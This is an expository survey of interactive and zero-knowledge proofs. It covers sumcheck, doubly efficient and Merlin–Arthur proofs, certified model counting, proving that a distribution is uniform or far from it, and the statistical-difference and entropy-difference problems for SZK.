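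The sign of a Hadamard gate is already a polynomial, 1 − 2ab, for bits a and b. The parties assign a variable to the output of every Toffoli gate, as they do for wires in an ordinary circuit, and multiply in factors that are zero unless every gate's output is correct and both paths end in the same accepting state. The resulting polynomial has low degree in each variable. Its sum over all 0/1 inputs is 2^h times the acceptance probability, a whole number between 0 and 2^h, so sumcheck works with any large enough prime above 2^h. If the original circuit uses other gates, the parties have to approximate them with Hadamard and Toffoli gates, and the proof then applies to the approximating circuit.

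The verifier doesn't need a quantum computer, and having one wouldn't be enough for the prover. A quantum computer can sample the circuit's output, but nobody knows how to use those samples to compute the exact sums that the prover must send. Practical tests of quantum devices therefore score the samples.

### The prover's work

The standard honest prover computes each message by evaluating the formula at every setting of the remaining variables. For 100 variables, the first message takes about 2^100 evaluations, or about 40 billion years at a trillion per second. If the formula is built from a circuit by giving each wire its own variable, the exponent is the number of wires.

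Sumcheck led to the theorem IP = PSPACE, which says that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier exist for exactly the problems solvable with polynomial memory. In *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025) give the prover's running time in the original protocol as 2^O(S log S) for a computation with memory S, though the computation itself may take far less time.

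Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum therefore asked for doubly efficient proofs, in which the prover's time is polynomial in the time T of the computation and the verifier's time is much less than T. Their protocol arranges the computation in layers of gates and encodes the values in each layer as a polynomial. The prover first makes a claim about the output. One run of sumcheck then reduces a claim about a layer to a claim about the value, at a random point, of the polynomial for the layer below. At the bottom layer, the verifier computes the value of the input's polynomial at a single point and checks the final claim against it. For a circuit of size T with D layers and a sufficiently regular structure, communication grows in proportion to D, up to factors polynomial in log T.

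The protocol can also check a brute-force count, which evaluates the original circuit on all 2^n inputs and adds up the results. The parties then don't need to name the wires, and the prover's time is exponential in the number of random bits rather than in the number of wires.

Much greater savings are possible if the accepted inputs can be counted without checking each one. Suppose a program reads 1,000 random bits one at a time and remembers only 20 bits between steps. There are 2^1000 possible inputs, but someone can count the accepted ones by recording, after each bit, how many strings lead to each of the 2^20 memory states. This takes about two billion additions. If the program's steps are simple, the counting computation has a few layers for each random bit, so the verifier's work depends mainly on the number of bits and only slightly on the number of additions.

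The protocol saves the verifier little if a computation has many layers. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum constructed doubly efficient proofs that have a constant number of rounds and work for any number of layers. The computation must use polynomial memory and take time at most n^((log n)^δ), where n is the input length and δ is a small constant. Berger and colleagues raised the time limit to n^O(√(log n / log log n)), the first improvement in nearly ten years. The new limit covers every polynomial-time count and some that take slightly longer, but a brute-force count takes exponential time, which is far over the limit.

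### Counting after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, most complexity theorists expected exact counting to take exponential time even for simple formulas. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most three variables per clause is satisfiable, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic each proved it false. A faster way to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists would not by itself give a faster way to count satisfying assignments. With two variables per clause, for example, deciding is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to count.

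However, both new algorithms count satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states this in its abstract. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm does so for any formula with a fixed maximum clause size in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), up to polynomial factors. This also refutes #ETH, the counting version of the hypothesis. *New Algorithms for #2-SAT and #3-SAT* had given an exponential bound for three-variable clauses, about 1.4423^m for m clauses.

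Neither Anthropic's algorithm nor OpenAI's is useful for counting in practice, because the saving grows extremely slowly. Even with 2^100 variables, log log n / √log n is 0.66, and the constant in front of it is large. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated how large a formula must be before the proved bound beats the best earlier algorithms. For counting with as many clauses as variables, the estimate was about 2^33858 clauses, which Majdoddin's improvements reduced to about 2^420. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

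The algorithms don't contradict the weaker hypothesis that counting the satisfying assignments of formulas with three-variable clauses takes more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for every constant ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that this hypothesis is equivalent to #SH, a similar hypothesis about formulas with clauses of any size. If #SH is true, no algorithm can count the satisfying assignments of formulas with two-variable clauses in time 2^((n+m)^(1−ε)).

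Giving each wire its own variable turns a circuit with s gates into a formula with at most 3s + 1 clauses. Anthropic's bound in terms of clauses then allows counting the accepted inputs in time 2^O(s/√log s). This is faster than trying all 2^n inputs only if the circuit has at most about n√log n gates, so most circuits of interest are too large to benefit.

A faster counting algorithm doesn't automatically give a faster prover. In the example, after the verifier picks 10 for x₁, the first clause becomes 10 − 9x₂, which equals 10 or 1, so the next message is a weighted sum instead of a count. Goenka and Jhanwar show that the new algorithms can compute these sums too, and that the prover needs at most n + 3m of them for its messages. If the number of clauses is at most a constant times the number of variables, the prover's time falls from about 2^n to 2^O(n/√log n), with no change for the verifier.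 Formulas that come from circuits always meet this condition, although n then counts all the wires.

The question is open for formulas with many more clauses. The counting algorithms first split such a formula into sparser ones whose counts add up to the original count. The sumcheck prover can't do that, because its messages depend on how the formula is written. If the example formula contained each clause twice, it would have the same four satisfying assignments, but the honest prover's first message would be 2X² + 1 instead of 2X + 1.

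### A proof in one message

Sumcheck needs one round for every variable. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) replaces these rounds with a single message from the prover, which the verifier checks using randomness. Such proofs are called Merlin–Arthur proofs, after the all-powerful prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur.

The protocol splits the n variables into two halves. Each setting of the first half has a partial count, the number of satisfying assignments that begin with that setting. The prover encodes all 2^(n/2) partial counts as values of one polynomial Q(t), so that Q(1) is the first partial count, Q(2) the second, and so on. To build Q, it writes each variable in the first half as a polynomial in t that gives the variable's value in the t-th setting. It then substitutes these polynomials into g and sums over all settings of the second half.

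The verifier picks a random t and computes Q(t) itself, which requires a sum over only the 2^(n/2) settings of the second half. If the result matches the value of the prover's polynomial at t, the verifier uses a fast algorithm to evaluate the polynomial at all 2^(n/2) settings of the first half and adds up the results. The length of the proof and the time to check it are both 2^(n/2), up to smaller factors. This disproved a conjecture that one-message randomized proofs could not do much better than trying all 2^n assignments.

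These smaller factors matter in practice. For a formula with 60 variables and 250 clauses of three variables, Q can have about 375 × 2^30 coefficients, which take up about three terabytes, whereas the prover's messages in sumcheck take up about six kilobytes. In intermediate versions, the parties split the variables into k + 1 blocks, and the prover sends k messages of about 2^(n/(k+1)) field elements each. Sumcheck is the extreme case, with one variable per block.

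For formulas with a fixed clause size, the 2026 counting algorithms are asymptotically faster than checking this proof, and they work without a prover. Williams's result also covers every circuit whose depth grows more slowly than n, including circuits with too many gates for the new algorithms to help. The method also works for sums of other low-degree polynomials, such as those for quantum circuits.

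### Certificates for exact counts

A certificate removes the remaining randomness, so a program can check the count with no chance of error. Certificates can't always be short unless NP = coNP, because a count of zero means the formula is unsatisfiable. But in practice, many formulas have enough structure for a certificate of manageable size.

Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) developed a certificate format called CPOG in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*. It builds on D4, a program that rewrites a formula as a graph of AND and OR operations. The branches of an AND must share no variables, and no assignment may satisfy more than one branch of an OR. A single pass through the graph, multiplying at every AND and adding at every OR, then gives the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. The example formula becomes "(not x₂ and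 x₁) or (x₂ and x₃)", which gives ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, or 4 of 8 assignments.

The certificate contains the graph and a step-by-step proof that the graph is equivalent to the original formula. Bryant and colleagues wrote a checker and proved in Lean that it is correct. D4 and the program that generates the proof don't have to be correct, because the checker rejects a graph that doesn't match the formula. CPOG also covers weighted counts, in which some assignments contribute more than others.

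On formulas from the 2022 model counting competition, the tools handled all but the largest graphs that D4 produced. For most formulas, the verified checker took at most four times as long as an unverified one built for speed.

MICE, a format by Johannes Fichte and colleagues, certifies only unweighted counts. Its proof rules follow the steps of common counting algorithms. In Bryant and colleagues' comparison, it didn't scale as well as CPOG, especially when many parts of a graph shared the same subgraph. CD4, a modified version of D4 that produces its own certificates, generally performed better than CPOG. But neither MICE nor CD4 has a formal proof of soundness, and Bryant and colleagues found that CD4's checker could accept a wrong count.

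The error came from a rule that is safe for proofs of unsatisfiability. The rule allows a proof to add a clause if this can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, even if the clause rules out some satisfying assignments. With three variables, the formula (x₁ or x₃) has six satisfying assignments. Adding (x₂ or not x₃) leaves four, and the rule permits it. A faulty or dishonest counter could count the second formula and have the result certified as the count for the first. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that this works against the actual checker, and fixed the error by allowing only clauses that every satisfying assignment of the formula satisfies. While proving their own format sound in Lean, they also discovered that its rule for OR operations needed extra conditions.

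## The claim that a distribution is uniform, or that it is not

A verifier can check a count by evaluating a formula or running a program, but a customer with a sample of purchase records can only compare the records with one another and with what the company says about them. When the verifier has only samples, the simplest claim to study is that a distribution D is uniform, meaning that each of the N outcomes has probability 1/N. Lottery operators and makers of random number generators make this claim about their products.

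Without a prover, the verifier can count collisions, which are pairs of equal samples. Two samples from the uniform distribution are equal with probability 1/N. If D is at distance ε from uniform, this probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/N. For example, a distribution that is uniform on half the domain produces collisions twice as often as the uniform distribution on the whole domain. Since s samples contain about s²/2 pairs, collisions start to appear when s is around √N.

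No other test works with far fewer samples. Suppose D is uniform on a randomly chosen half of the domain, and the verifier doesn't know which half. If no sample repeats, the samples look exactly like distinct samples from the whole domain. With N = 2^40 and 10,000 samples, the chance of a collision is below 0.01%.

### A full description as a proof

The generic protocol of Chiesa and Gur works for every property. The prover sends a complete description D′ of the distribution D, and the verifier checks D′ against the property and then against its own samples from D. If D is at distance ε or more from the property, a lying prover fails one of these checks. A D′ close to D is far from the property and fails the first, and a D′ far from D fails the second.

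Testing whether D equals a known D′ is hardly more difficult than testing for uniformity. If D′ gives an outcome probability 3/N, the verifier can split that outcome into three new ones and assign each sample of it to one of the three at random. Splitting all outcomes this way makes D′ nearly uniform, and a distribution far from D′ stays far from the transformed D′. The test needs on the order of √N/ε² samples. In their detailed proof, Chiesa and Gur round the probabilities in the description to steps smaller than 1/N, which keeps the total rounding error to about ε²/√N, too small for this test to detect.

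Some distributions need fewer samples. If D′ puts nearly all its probability on M outcomes, about √M samples are enough. The number of heads in N coin flips, for example, almost always falls in a range of about √N values, so testing this distribution takes about N^(1/4) samples.

For some properties, the number of samples doesn't depend on N. Suppose the prover claims that at most half of all outcomes are possible. It sends a list of the possible outcomes, and the verifier rejects if a sample isn't on the list. If D is at distance 0.1 or more from every distribution with so few outcomes, any list of that size misses at least 10% of the probability, and 44 samples are enough for the verifier to reject with probability 99%. However, for N = 2^40 the list takes up about 137 gigabytes, even at one bit per outcome.

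### Why a prover can't help with uniformity

The generic protocol saves no samples when the claim is that a distribution is uniform, because the verifier already knows the uniform distribution and gains nothing from a description of it. Chiesa and Gur prove that no one-message proof can do better, and their argument also covers protocols with more messages.

1. By completeness, an honest prover has a strategy that makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3 when D is uniform.
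2. In general, the honest prover's replies depend on D and on the verifier's messages. But this claim is true of only one distribution, which everyone knows, so the strategy is fixed in advance.
3. The verifier can therefore work out the replies itself and play both parts. This may take a very long time, but it takes no extra samples.
4. If D is uniform, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3, as it would with a real prover.
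5. If D is far from uniform, the simulated prover is still one possible prover. Soundness holds against all of them, so the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

The verifier now has a test for uniformity that uses s samples and no prover. Every such test needs on the order of √N/ε² samples, so s must be at least that large.

Private coins don't help, because the verifier still has access to its own coins when it simulates the prover. Canonne and colleagues note that additional provers don't help either, since the verifier can simulate all of them. An argument system has the same limit if its honest prover stays within the bound on computing power, because soundness then holds against the simulated prover too.

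The argument extends to properties with many members if one of them is hard to distinguish from everything far from the property. For instance, a distribution is monotone if its probabilities never increase from one outcome to the next. The uniform distribution is monotone, while a distribution that is uniform on a random half of the domain is usually far from monotone. Telling these two apart takes about √N samples, so proving that a distribution is monotone takes at least that many. Proving that two unknown distributions are equal also takes at least that many, because one of them might be uniform. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) uses a similar simulation, with a prover who knows only a reference distribution, to turn lower bounds for testing into lower bounds for verification.

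For N = 2^40, √N is about a million, and drawing that many samples may be feasible. But there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, so certifying that a source produces them uniformly would take about 10^235 samples. Drawing a billion samples per second since the Big Bang would have yielded fewer than 10^27. Real texts are far from uniform, but the simulation argument applies to any claim that names a single distribution. If the named distribution is uniform over 2^200 of these texts, the verifier needs about 2^100, or 10^30, samples.

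### Message length, public coins and secrets

When a claim is true of many distributions, the prover can give the verifier useful information, and Chiesa and Gur show how much this can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a proof is one message of p bits, and the verifier uses s samples to check it. A tester without a prover could try all 2^p possible messages and accept if any of them would convince the verifier. To prevent a false message from succeeding by luck, the tester checks each message on about p separate batches of s samples and takes a majority vote. It can use the same batches for every message, because the samples don't depend on the message. This test uses about p·s samples, so p·s must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed to test without a prover.

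In public-coin protocols with several rounds, a prover's strategy specifies a reply to every possible challenge, so there are too many strategies for the tester to try. Chiesa and Gur's tester instead builds a tree of all possible conversations and uses one set of samples to decide whether the verifier would accept at the end of each. It then works backwards through the tree, averaging over the verifier's random messages and choosing the prover's best replies, to find how well the best prover would do. The number of bits exchanged takes the place of p, however many rounds there are.

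For example, estimating the support size of a distribution over 2^40 outcomes takes about 40 billion samples without a prover. A public-coin protocol that uses a million samples must exchange at least about 40,000 bits, ignoring constant factors.

Chiesa and Gur also give a protocol that nearly reaches this limit when both numbers are about √N. It assumes that every possible outcome has probability at least about 1/N. The parties divide the 2^40 outcomes into 2^20 blocks of equal size, and the prover states how many possible outcomes each block contains. The verifier picks a few blocks at random, and the prover lists the possible outcomes in them. The verifier then draws about a million samples and rejects if any sample falls in a chosen block but isn't on the list. A prover who greatly understates the total must omit many possible outcomes from many blocks, so the list for at least one chosen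 block probably has large gaps.

Private coins can reduce the number of samples far more. Suppose the N outcomes are numbered, and the prover claims that no two neighbouring numbers are both possible. Without a prover, the verifier needs roughly √N samples to test this. With a prover, the verifier draws a number, secretly flips a coin, adds 1 if it comes up heads, and sends the result. The prover must then identify the original number.

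If only odd numbers are possible and the prover receives 8, the verifier's original sample must have been 7. If D is uniform over all numbers, 7 and 8 are equally likely, so the prover identifies the original correctly only about half the time, and the verifier catches it with probability 99% using seven samples. For distributions at distance ε from the property, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε samples. The verifier can't work out the prover's answers itself, because the correct answer to 8 would be different if only even numbers were possible. The tree of conversations doesn't help either, because the verifier's message depends on its sample.

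In this protocol, the verifier's message reveals nearly everything about its sample. Du and colleagues study the case where the samples are sensitive and the verifier must protect them with differential privacy, which limits how much one sample can change the probability of any conversation. They prove that if the limit is a factor of about 1 + 1/√s for s samples (a 1% change for 10,000 samples), apart from a tiny additional allowance, every one-round private-coin protocol can be replaced by a public-coin protocol with the same number of samples and about the same communication. With such strong privacy, a different set of samples from D would usually lead to nearly the same message, so the prover can work out a likely message from D alone. When the privacy requirement is very loose, private coins still help.

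### Proving that a distribution is not uniform

Canonne and colleagues point out that a data buyer has little use for a proof of uniformity, since anyone can generate uniform noise. A seller would rather prove that the data have some structure, and so are far from uniform.

Without a prover, the claims that a distribution D is uniform and that it is far from uniform are equally hard to test, because swapping "accept" and "reject" turns a test for one into a test for the other. Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, explain that adding a prover breaks this symmetry. The honest prover must convince the verifier when the claim is true, but no prover may convince it when the claim is false. A huge number of distributions are far from uniform, and the verifier doesn't know which of them D is, so it can't simulate the honest prover for the claim that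 D is far from uniform.

The protocol of Canonne and colleagues is the burger test with D and the uniform distribution as the two burgers:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads it draws a sample from D, and on tails it picks an outcome uniformly at random. It sends the outcome to the prover.
2. The prover guesses whether the outcome is a sample or a uniform draw.
3. The verifier accepts if the guess is right.

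Let S be the set of outcomes for which the prover answers "sample", and let D(S) and U(S) be the probabilities of S under D and the uniform distribution. The prover is right if a sample falls in S or a uniform draw falls outside it, so the verifier accepts with probability

½·D(S) + ½·(1 − U(S)) = ½ + ½·(D(S) − U(S)).

The largest possible value of D(S) − U(S) is the total variation distance between D and the uniform distribution. An honest prover achieves it by answering "sample" whenever D(x) is at least 1/N. Choosing S at random can't do better, because the result is an average over fixed choices of S. The highest possible acceptance probability is therefore (1 + distance)/2.

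If D is uniform on half the domain, its distance from the uniform distribution on the whole domain is 1/2. The prover recognises every sample from D, because it falls in that half, but mistakes half of the uniform draws for samples from D. The verifier therefore accepts a single round with probability 3/4. If D is uniform on the whole domain, no prover can guess correctly with probability greater than 1/2. The verifier can play 148 rounds and accept if the prover is right in more than 5/8 of them, which limits the probability of error to 1% by Hoeffding's inequality.

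The number of rounds doesn't depend on N, because the acceptance probability depends only on the distance. The whole exchange takes less than a kilobyte for N = 2^40 and about 29 kilobytes for the texts of 100 tokens, for which 148 samples are still enough.

The protocol also tolerates small deviations. If the prover claims that the distance from uniform is at least b, and the verifier must reject whenever it is at most a, then 8·ln(100)/(b − a)² rounds are enough for an error of 1%. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.25, that is 14,737 rounds. Without a prover, distinguishing these cases would take about 40 billion samples for N = 2^40.

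A verifier can therefore use few samples to catch a company that overstates its data's distance from uniform. Catching a company that understates it takes at least about √N samples, because the simulation argument applies to a claimed distance of zero. Pairs of distributions given as circuits can be converted efficiently so that close pairs become far apart and far pairs become close. Canonne and colleagues observe that no such conversion can work with much fewer than √N samples from the distributions, since it would let their protocol prove uniformity with fewer samples than the lower bound allows.

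A large distance from uniform doesn't make data valuable. A collection of one record repeated four billion times is almost as far from uniform as possible, and its seller would pass nearly every round. The honest prover also has to know which outcomes are more likely than 1/N, although Goldreich and colleagues give protocols in which it has only samples.

### Farness from other distributions and from whole classes

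The verifier can replace the uniform distribution with any other distribution it can sample from. For example, a seller might want to prove that the product bought and the buyer's age are related. The verifier can make an independent pair by taking the product from one record and the age from another. It sends the prover either such a pair or the product and age from a single record, and the prover guesses which it received. If product and age are independent, both kinds of pair have the same distribution and the prover can only guess at random. Each round needs at most two samples.

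Canonne and colleagues extend this to classes of distributions that the verifier can learn from few samples, even if D is only close to the class. To check that D is far from monotone, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It applies a learning method for monotone distributions to its samples. The result H must be close to D if D is close to monotone.
2. If H is itself far from monotone, the verifier accepts, because D can't be close to monotone.
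3. Otherwise, it sends H to the prover and plays the guessing game with H in place of the uniform distribution.

If D is monotone, H is close to D, so the prover can do little better than guess at random. If D is far from monotone but H is close to monotone, D and H must be far apart, so an honest prover can distinguish them.

Learning H uses nearly all the samples. For monotone distributions, it takes on the order of (log N)/ε³ samples, where ε is the accuracy, or tens of thousands when N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1. The same approach works for histograms with a fixed number of steps and for log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. All these classes contain the uniform distribution, so proving that D belongs to one of them still takes at least about √N samples.

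### What the verifier learns about the data

According to Canonne and colleagues, earlier protocols let the verifier learn the whole histogram of the data. A seller may want to prove a claim without revealing so much. A zero-knowledge protocol reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, because the verifier could have generated everything it sees without the prover, using about the same number of samples.

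The 148-round version is not zero-knowledge. When D is uniform on half the domain, about 74 of the challenges are uniform draws. For each of these, the prover's answer reveals whether the outcome is in the half that D covers. The verifier could not have learned this from a few samples.

If the prover were always right, its answers would only repeat the verifier's own coin flips. The verifier can get close to this by sending batches of 20 outcomes, either all samples from D or all uniform draws. The prover answers "samples" if all 20 lie in the right half, and is wrong less than once in two million batches. If D is uniform on the whole domain, the prover has only an even chance of being right on each batch, so requiring seven correct answers in a row keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%. The verifier can imitate the conversation by writing down seven correct answers itself,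 and these match an honest prover's answers except with a probability of about three in a million.

But batches also magnify small distances. If D is uniform on 95% of the domain, its distance from uniform is only 0.05, but a prover can identify 82% of the batches. Canonne and colleagues therefore use polarization, a way of combining samples that pushes large distances towards 1 and small ones towards 0. It works if the distance the verifier must reject is less than the square of the claimed distance. For a claimed distance of 1/2, the distance to reject must be below 1/4. The number of samples is still constant.

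This guarantee covers only an honest verifier, one that follows the protocol. In the basic game, a dishonest verifier could send an outcome of its choice instead of drawing one, and the answer would reveal whether that outcome's probability is at least 1/N. Canonne and colleagues leave open which protocols can be made safe against dishonest verifiers, and whether there is a general method for doing so.

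### Two sellers with different data

Suppose two companies each know only their own distribution and want to prove to a buyer that their data sets are different. The buyer wants varied data and would pay more for both sets if they differ. Without provers, the buyer would need about 100 million samples to check this for N = 2^40.

In the protocol of Canonne and colleagues, the buyer secretly picks one of the two data sets, draws a record from it and sends the record to both companies. Each company replies with the approximate probability of that record in its own data. The buyer guesses that the record came from the data set with the higher reported probability, and accepts if the guess is correct.

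If the distributions are equal, the record contains no information about which data set the buyer picked, so the buyer accepts with probability 1/2 whatever the companies report, even if they share all their data. If the distributions are at distance 1/2 and the companies are honest, the buyer accepts with probability at least 5/8. Without rounding, this bound would be 3/4. With 590 rounds of one sample each, the error is below 1%.

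If everyone follows the protocol, the companies learn little about each other's data, because each sees only random records drawn from one data set or the other. The buyer learns the approximate probability of each record in both data sets, which a few samples couldn't reveal, so the protocol is not zero-knowledge for the buyer.

Canonne and colleagues also give a version that is perfectly zero-knowledge for an honest buyer. Each company says only which data set it thinks the record came from, and the buyer accepts if both are right. But an honest pair is sure to succeed only if the data sets share no outcomes. It is an open question whether two companies can prove a smaller difference without revealing more to the buyer.

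## The claim that two circuits sample from different distributions

A prover can show that two distributions are far apart with a few samples, but showing that they are close requires at least about √N samples, where N is the number of possible outcomes. For circuits with 100 output bits, √N is about 10^15. If the verifier has the circuits that generate the samples, however, it can check either claim with the prover's help in time polynomial in the size of the circuits.

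Two problems about pairs of circuits are central here. In both, the circuits turn m random bits into n output bits.

- Statistical Difference: are the two output distributions at distance at least 2/3, or at most 1/3?
- Entropy Difference: which of the two circuits has the higher output entropy, if the entropies differ by more than one bit?

Pairs that fit neither description of a problem don't count as instances of it.

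Many other questions can be restated in this form. One example is whether two graphs are identical except for the names of their points. Each circuit randomly shuffles the names of one graph's points and outputs the resulting graph. The two distributions are identical if the graphs differ only in those names; otherwise they have no outcome in common, and their distance is 1.

### Statistical zero knowledge

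The guessing game also works for two circuits, and the best prover guesses correctly with probability (1 + distance)/2. An interactive proof is statistical zero knowledge if a simulator, a polynomial-time program without access to the prover, can imitate the conversation whenever the claim is true. The total variation distance between real and simulated conversations must be negligible, meaning smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough.

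A simulator for the guessing game flips the verifier's coin, runs the chosen circuit, and records the result of the flip as the prover's answer. The simulated answers are always right, but a real prover answers wrongly with probability (1 − distance)/2. At distance 2/3, this probability is one in six, so a real prover has a 97% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 rounds. At distance 1 − 10^−12, that chance falls to about 10^−11, so the game reveals almost nothing.

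The class SZK contains every problem that has a statistical zero-knowledge proof. Sahai and Vadhan (2003) proved in *A Complete Problem for Statistical Zero Knowledge* that Statistical Difference is complete for this class. This means that it belongs to SZK and that an efficient program can convert any instance of any problem in SZK into a pair of circuits whose output distributions are far apart if the original answer is yes and close if it is no. Results about such pairs therefore have consequences for every statistical zero-knowledge proof.

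### Polarization

To prove that Statistical Difference is in SZK, Sahai and Vadhan had to raise distances of 2/3 or more to nearly 1 before the game starts, without raising distances of 1/3 or less that far. Their method, polarization, alternates two operations. The following example starts with one pair of circuits at distance 0.9 and another at distance 0.3.

1. XOR. The first new circuit picks five random bits with an even sum, runs C₀ for every 0 and C₁ for every 1, and outputs the five samples. The second does the same with an odd sum. Telling the new circuits apart means guessing whether the sum is even or odd. For a single bit, the best guesser's chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong equals the distance, and for a sum these advantages multiply. The distances become 0.9^5, or about 0.59, and 0.3^5, or about 0.0024.
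2. Independent copies. Each circuit now outputs 20 independent samples of the kind made in the first step. This multiplies a distance by at most 20, so the small one stays below 0.05. For the other pair, some event has probabilities that differ by 0.59. Counting how often it occurs in 20 samples, and setting a threshold halfway, identifies the circuit with an error of at most 3.1% in either direction, by Hoeffding's inequality. The large distance is therefore at least 0.93.

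A second XOR brings the distances much closer to 0 and 1. First, using 205 copies instead of 20 keeps the small distance below 1/2 and raises the large one above 1 − 10^−15. Taking the XOR of 40 such samples then brings the small distance below 10^−12 and keeps the large one above 1 − 3 × 10^−14. Each new sample takes 5 × 205 × 40 = 41,000 runs of the original circuits. In 20 rounds of the game, a prover can now pass off a close pair as a far one with probability only about one in a million, and the simulation is still almost perfect.

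The new samples are also 41,000 times as long. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) shows that, for a given output length, there is a limit to how close methods that treat the circuits as black boxes can bring the distances to 0 or 1.

### Pairs that polarize the wrong way

Sahai and Vadhan's method works if the square of the larger distance exceeds the smaller distance. The condition holds for 0.9 and 0.3, since 0.81 is more than 0.3, and for 2/3 and 1/3, since 4/9 is more than 1/3, but not for 0.5 and 0.3, since 0.25 is less than 0.3. Bringing a distance δ close to 1 can take on the order of 1/δ² copies, while a distance β can become large after 1/β copies.

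Taking several copies of each circuit can reverse which of two pairs is further apart. In the first pair, one circuit outputs heads 75% of the time and the other 25%, so their distance is 0.5. In the second pair, each circuit outputs a blank 70% of the time and its own name otherwise, so their distance is 0.3. With five copies of each circuit, the distance grows to 0.79 for the first pair and 0.83 for the second. Starting with an XOR makes this reversal worse.

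The difference is in how the evidence is spread over the outcomes. If someone picks one of the two circuits at random and runs it, the imbalance θ of an outcome is the probability that it came from C₁ minus the probability that it came from C₀. The distance is the average of |θ|. For the coins, |θ| is always 0.5. For the circuits with names, it is 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. The average of θ² is therefore 0.25 for the coins, but 0.30 for the circuits with names.

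*Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime* (Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2019) shows how to polarize pairs according to the average of θ², a measure called triangular discrimination. The two averages need to differ by only 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. Since the average of θ² lies between the squared distance and the distance, this covers every case in which the old condition holds by such a margin, and some others. For example, if the circuits in the first pair output their names half the time, the pair's average is 0.5. The method can separate it from a pair with an average of 0.3, even though the old condition fails because 0.5² is less than 0.3.

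The method still ranks the coins and the circuits with names in the wrong order. According to Berman and colleagues, Thomas Holenstein and Renato Renner showed that the condition on the squared distance is necessary for any method in which the choice of circuits to run does not depend on their outputs. All polarization methods known in 2019 worked this way.

### Proving that one circuit has more entropy

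Polarization lets a prover show that two circuits sample from distributions that are far apart, without revealing anything else. Showing that the distributions are close requires Entropy Difference, which Goldreich and Vadhan (1998) introduced in *Comparing Entropies in Statistical Zero-Knowledge with Applications to the Structure of SZK*.

The protocol is simplest for flat distributions, in which all possible outcomes are equally likely. Suppose circuits X and Y each read 100 random bits and have flat output distributions, with entropies of 60 and 40 bits. X then has 2^60 possible outcomes and Y has 2^40. The prover can use the lower-bound protocol for set sizes to show that X has many outcomes, but that protocol can't show that Y has few.

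However, Y divides its 2^100 inputs equally among its outcomes. If there are only 2^40 outcomes, each comes from 2^60 inputs, and the prover can show that this set of inputs is large. An upper bound on the entropy thus becomes a lower bound on the size of a set whose members the verifier can check. One run proves both halves of the claim:

1. The prover runs Y on a random input and sends the outcome y.
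2. The verifier sends a random hash function with 100-bit values.
3. The prover looks for a pair (x, r) that hashes to zero, where x is a possible outcome of X and r is an input on which Y outputs y. It sends a random such pair, together with an input q on which X outputs x.
4. The verifier runs the circuits on q and r and checks the hash value.

There are 2^60 × 2^60 = 2^120 suitable pairs, of which about 2^20 hash to zero. If the entropies were reversed, there would be only 2^40 × 2^40 = 2^80 pairs, and the prover could answer with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million.

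The verifier learns neither entropy, because the length of the hash depends only on the number of input bits. A simulator can produce the conversation in reverse. It runs both circuits on random inputs q and r, notes the outcomes x and y, and then picks a random hash function that maps (x, r) to zero.

Most distributions aren't flat. If Y outputs a string of 100 zeros half the time and 100 random bits otherwise, its entropy is about 51 bits. A prover who chooses the string of zeros as y can make the entropy look like one bit, because half of all inputs produce that string. Goldreich and Vadhan therefore run each circuit k times and treat the list of outcomes as a single outcome. The difference between the two circuits' entropies grows in proportion to k, but the typical deviation from flatness grows only in proportion to √k.

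The prover could still pick an atypical list. Two subprotocols by Tatsuaki Okamoto prevent this. In the first, the prover proposes a list y, and a short exchange forces it to replace y with another list. If the old list was much too likely, the new one is noticeably less likely, and enough repetitions produce a nearly typical list. The second subprotocol tests that x is not too unlikely. If the protocol didn't have to be zero knowledge, the verifier could draw y itself, but it would then learn a second input that produces the same outcome, which it might not have been able to find alone.

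The protocol is far too slow for practical use. Goldreich and Vadhan set the number of runs, k, to 2^16·m^6·s, where m is the number of input bits and s is the length of the circuits' description in bits. For m = 100 and s = 10,000, k is about 7 × 10^20.

The prover can prove a bound on the Shannon entropy of a single circuit by comparing it with a circuit that outputs a known number of random bits. This works for lower bounds as well as upper bounds. A prover probably can't establish lower bounds on min-entropy in general in a constant number of rounds. Shannon entropy is easier because it is an average. If one 100-bit string has probability 2^−50 and all others are equally likely, the min-entropy is 50 bits instead of 100, but the Shannon entropy falls by less than 10^−13 bits.

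### Why every such proof compares entropies

Goldreich and Vadhan also proved that Entropy Difference is complete for SZK. They take the simulator of an arbitrary statistical zero-knowledge proof and measure how much randomness the simulated verifier contributes.

If the real verifier uses ℓ random bits and reveals them at the end, its messages add ℓ bits of entropy to a real conversation. When the claim is true, the simulated verifier's messages add almost as much to a simulated conversation. When the claim is false, a real verifier would seldom accept. The simulator can still produce accepting conversations, but only by making the prover's answers depend on later verifier messages. Those messages are then partly predictable from the prover's earlier answers, so they add fewer than ℓ bits.

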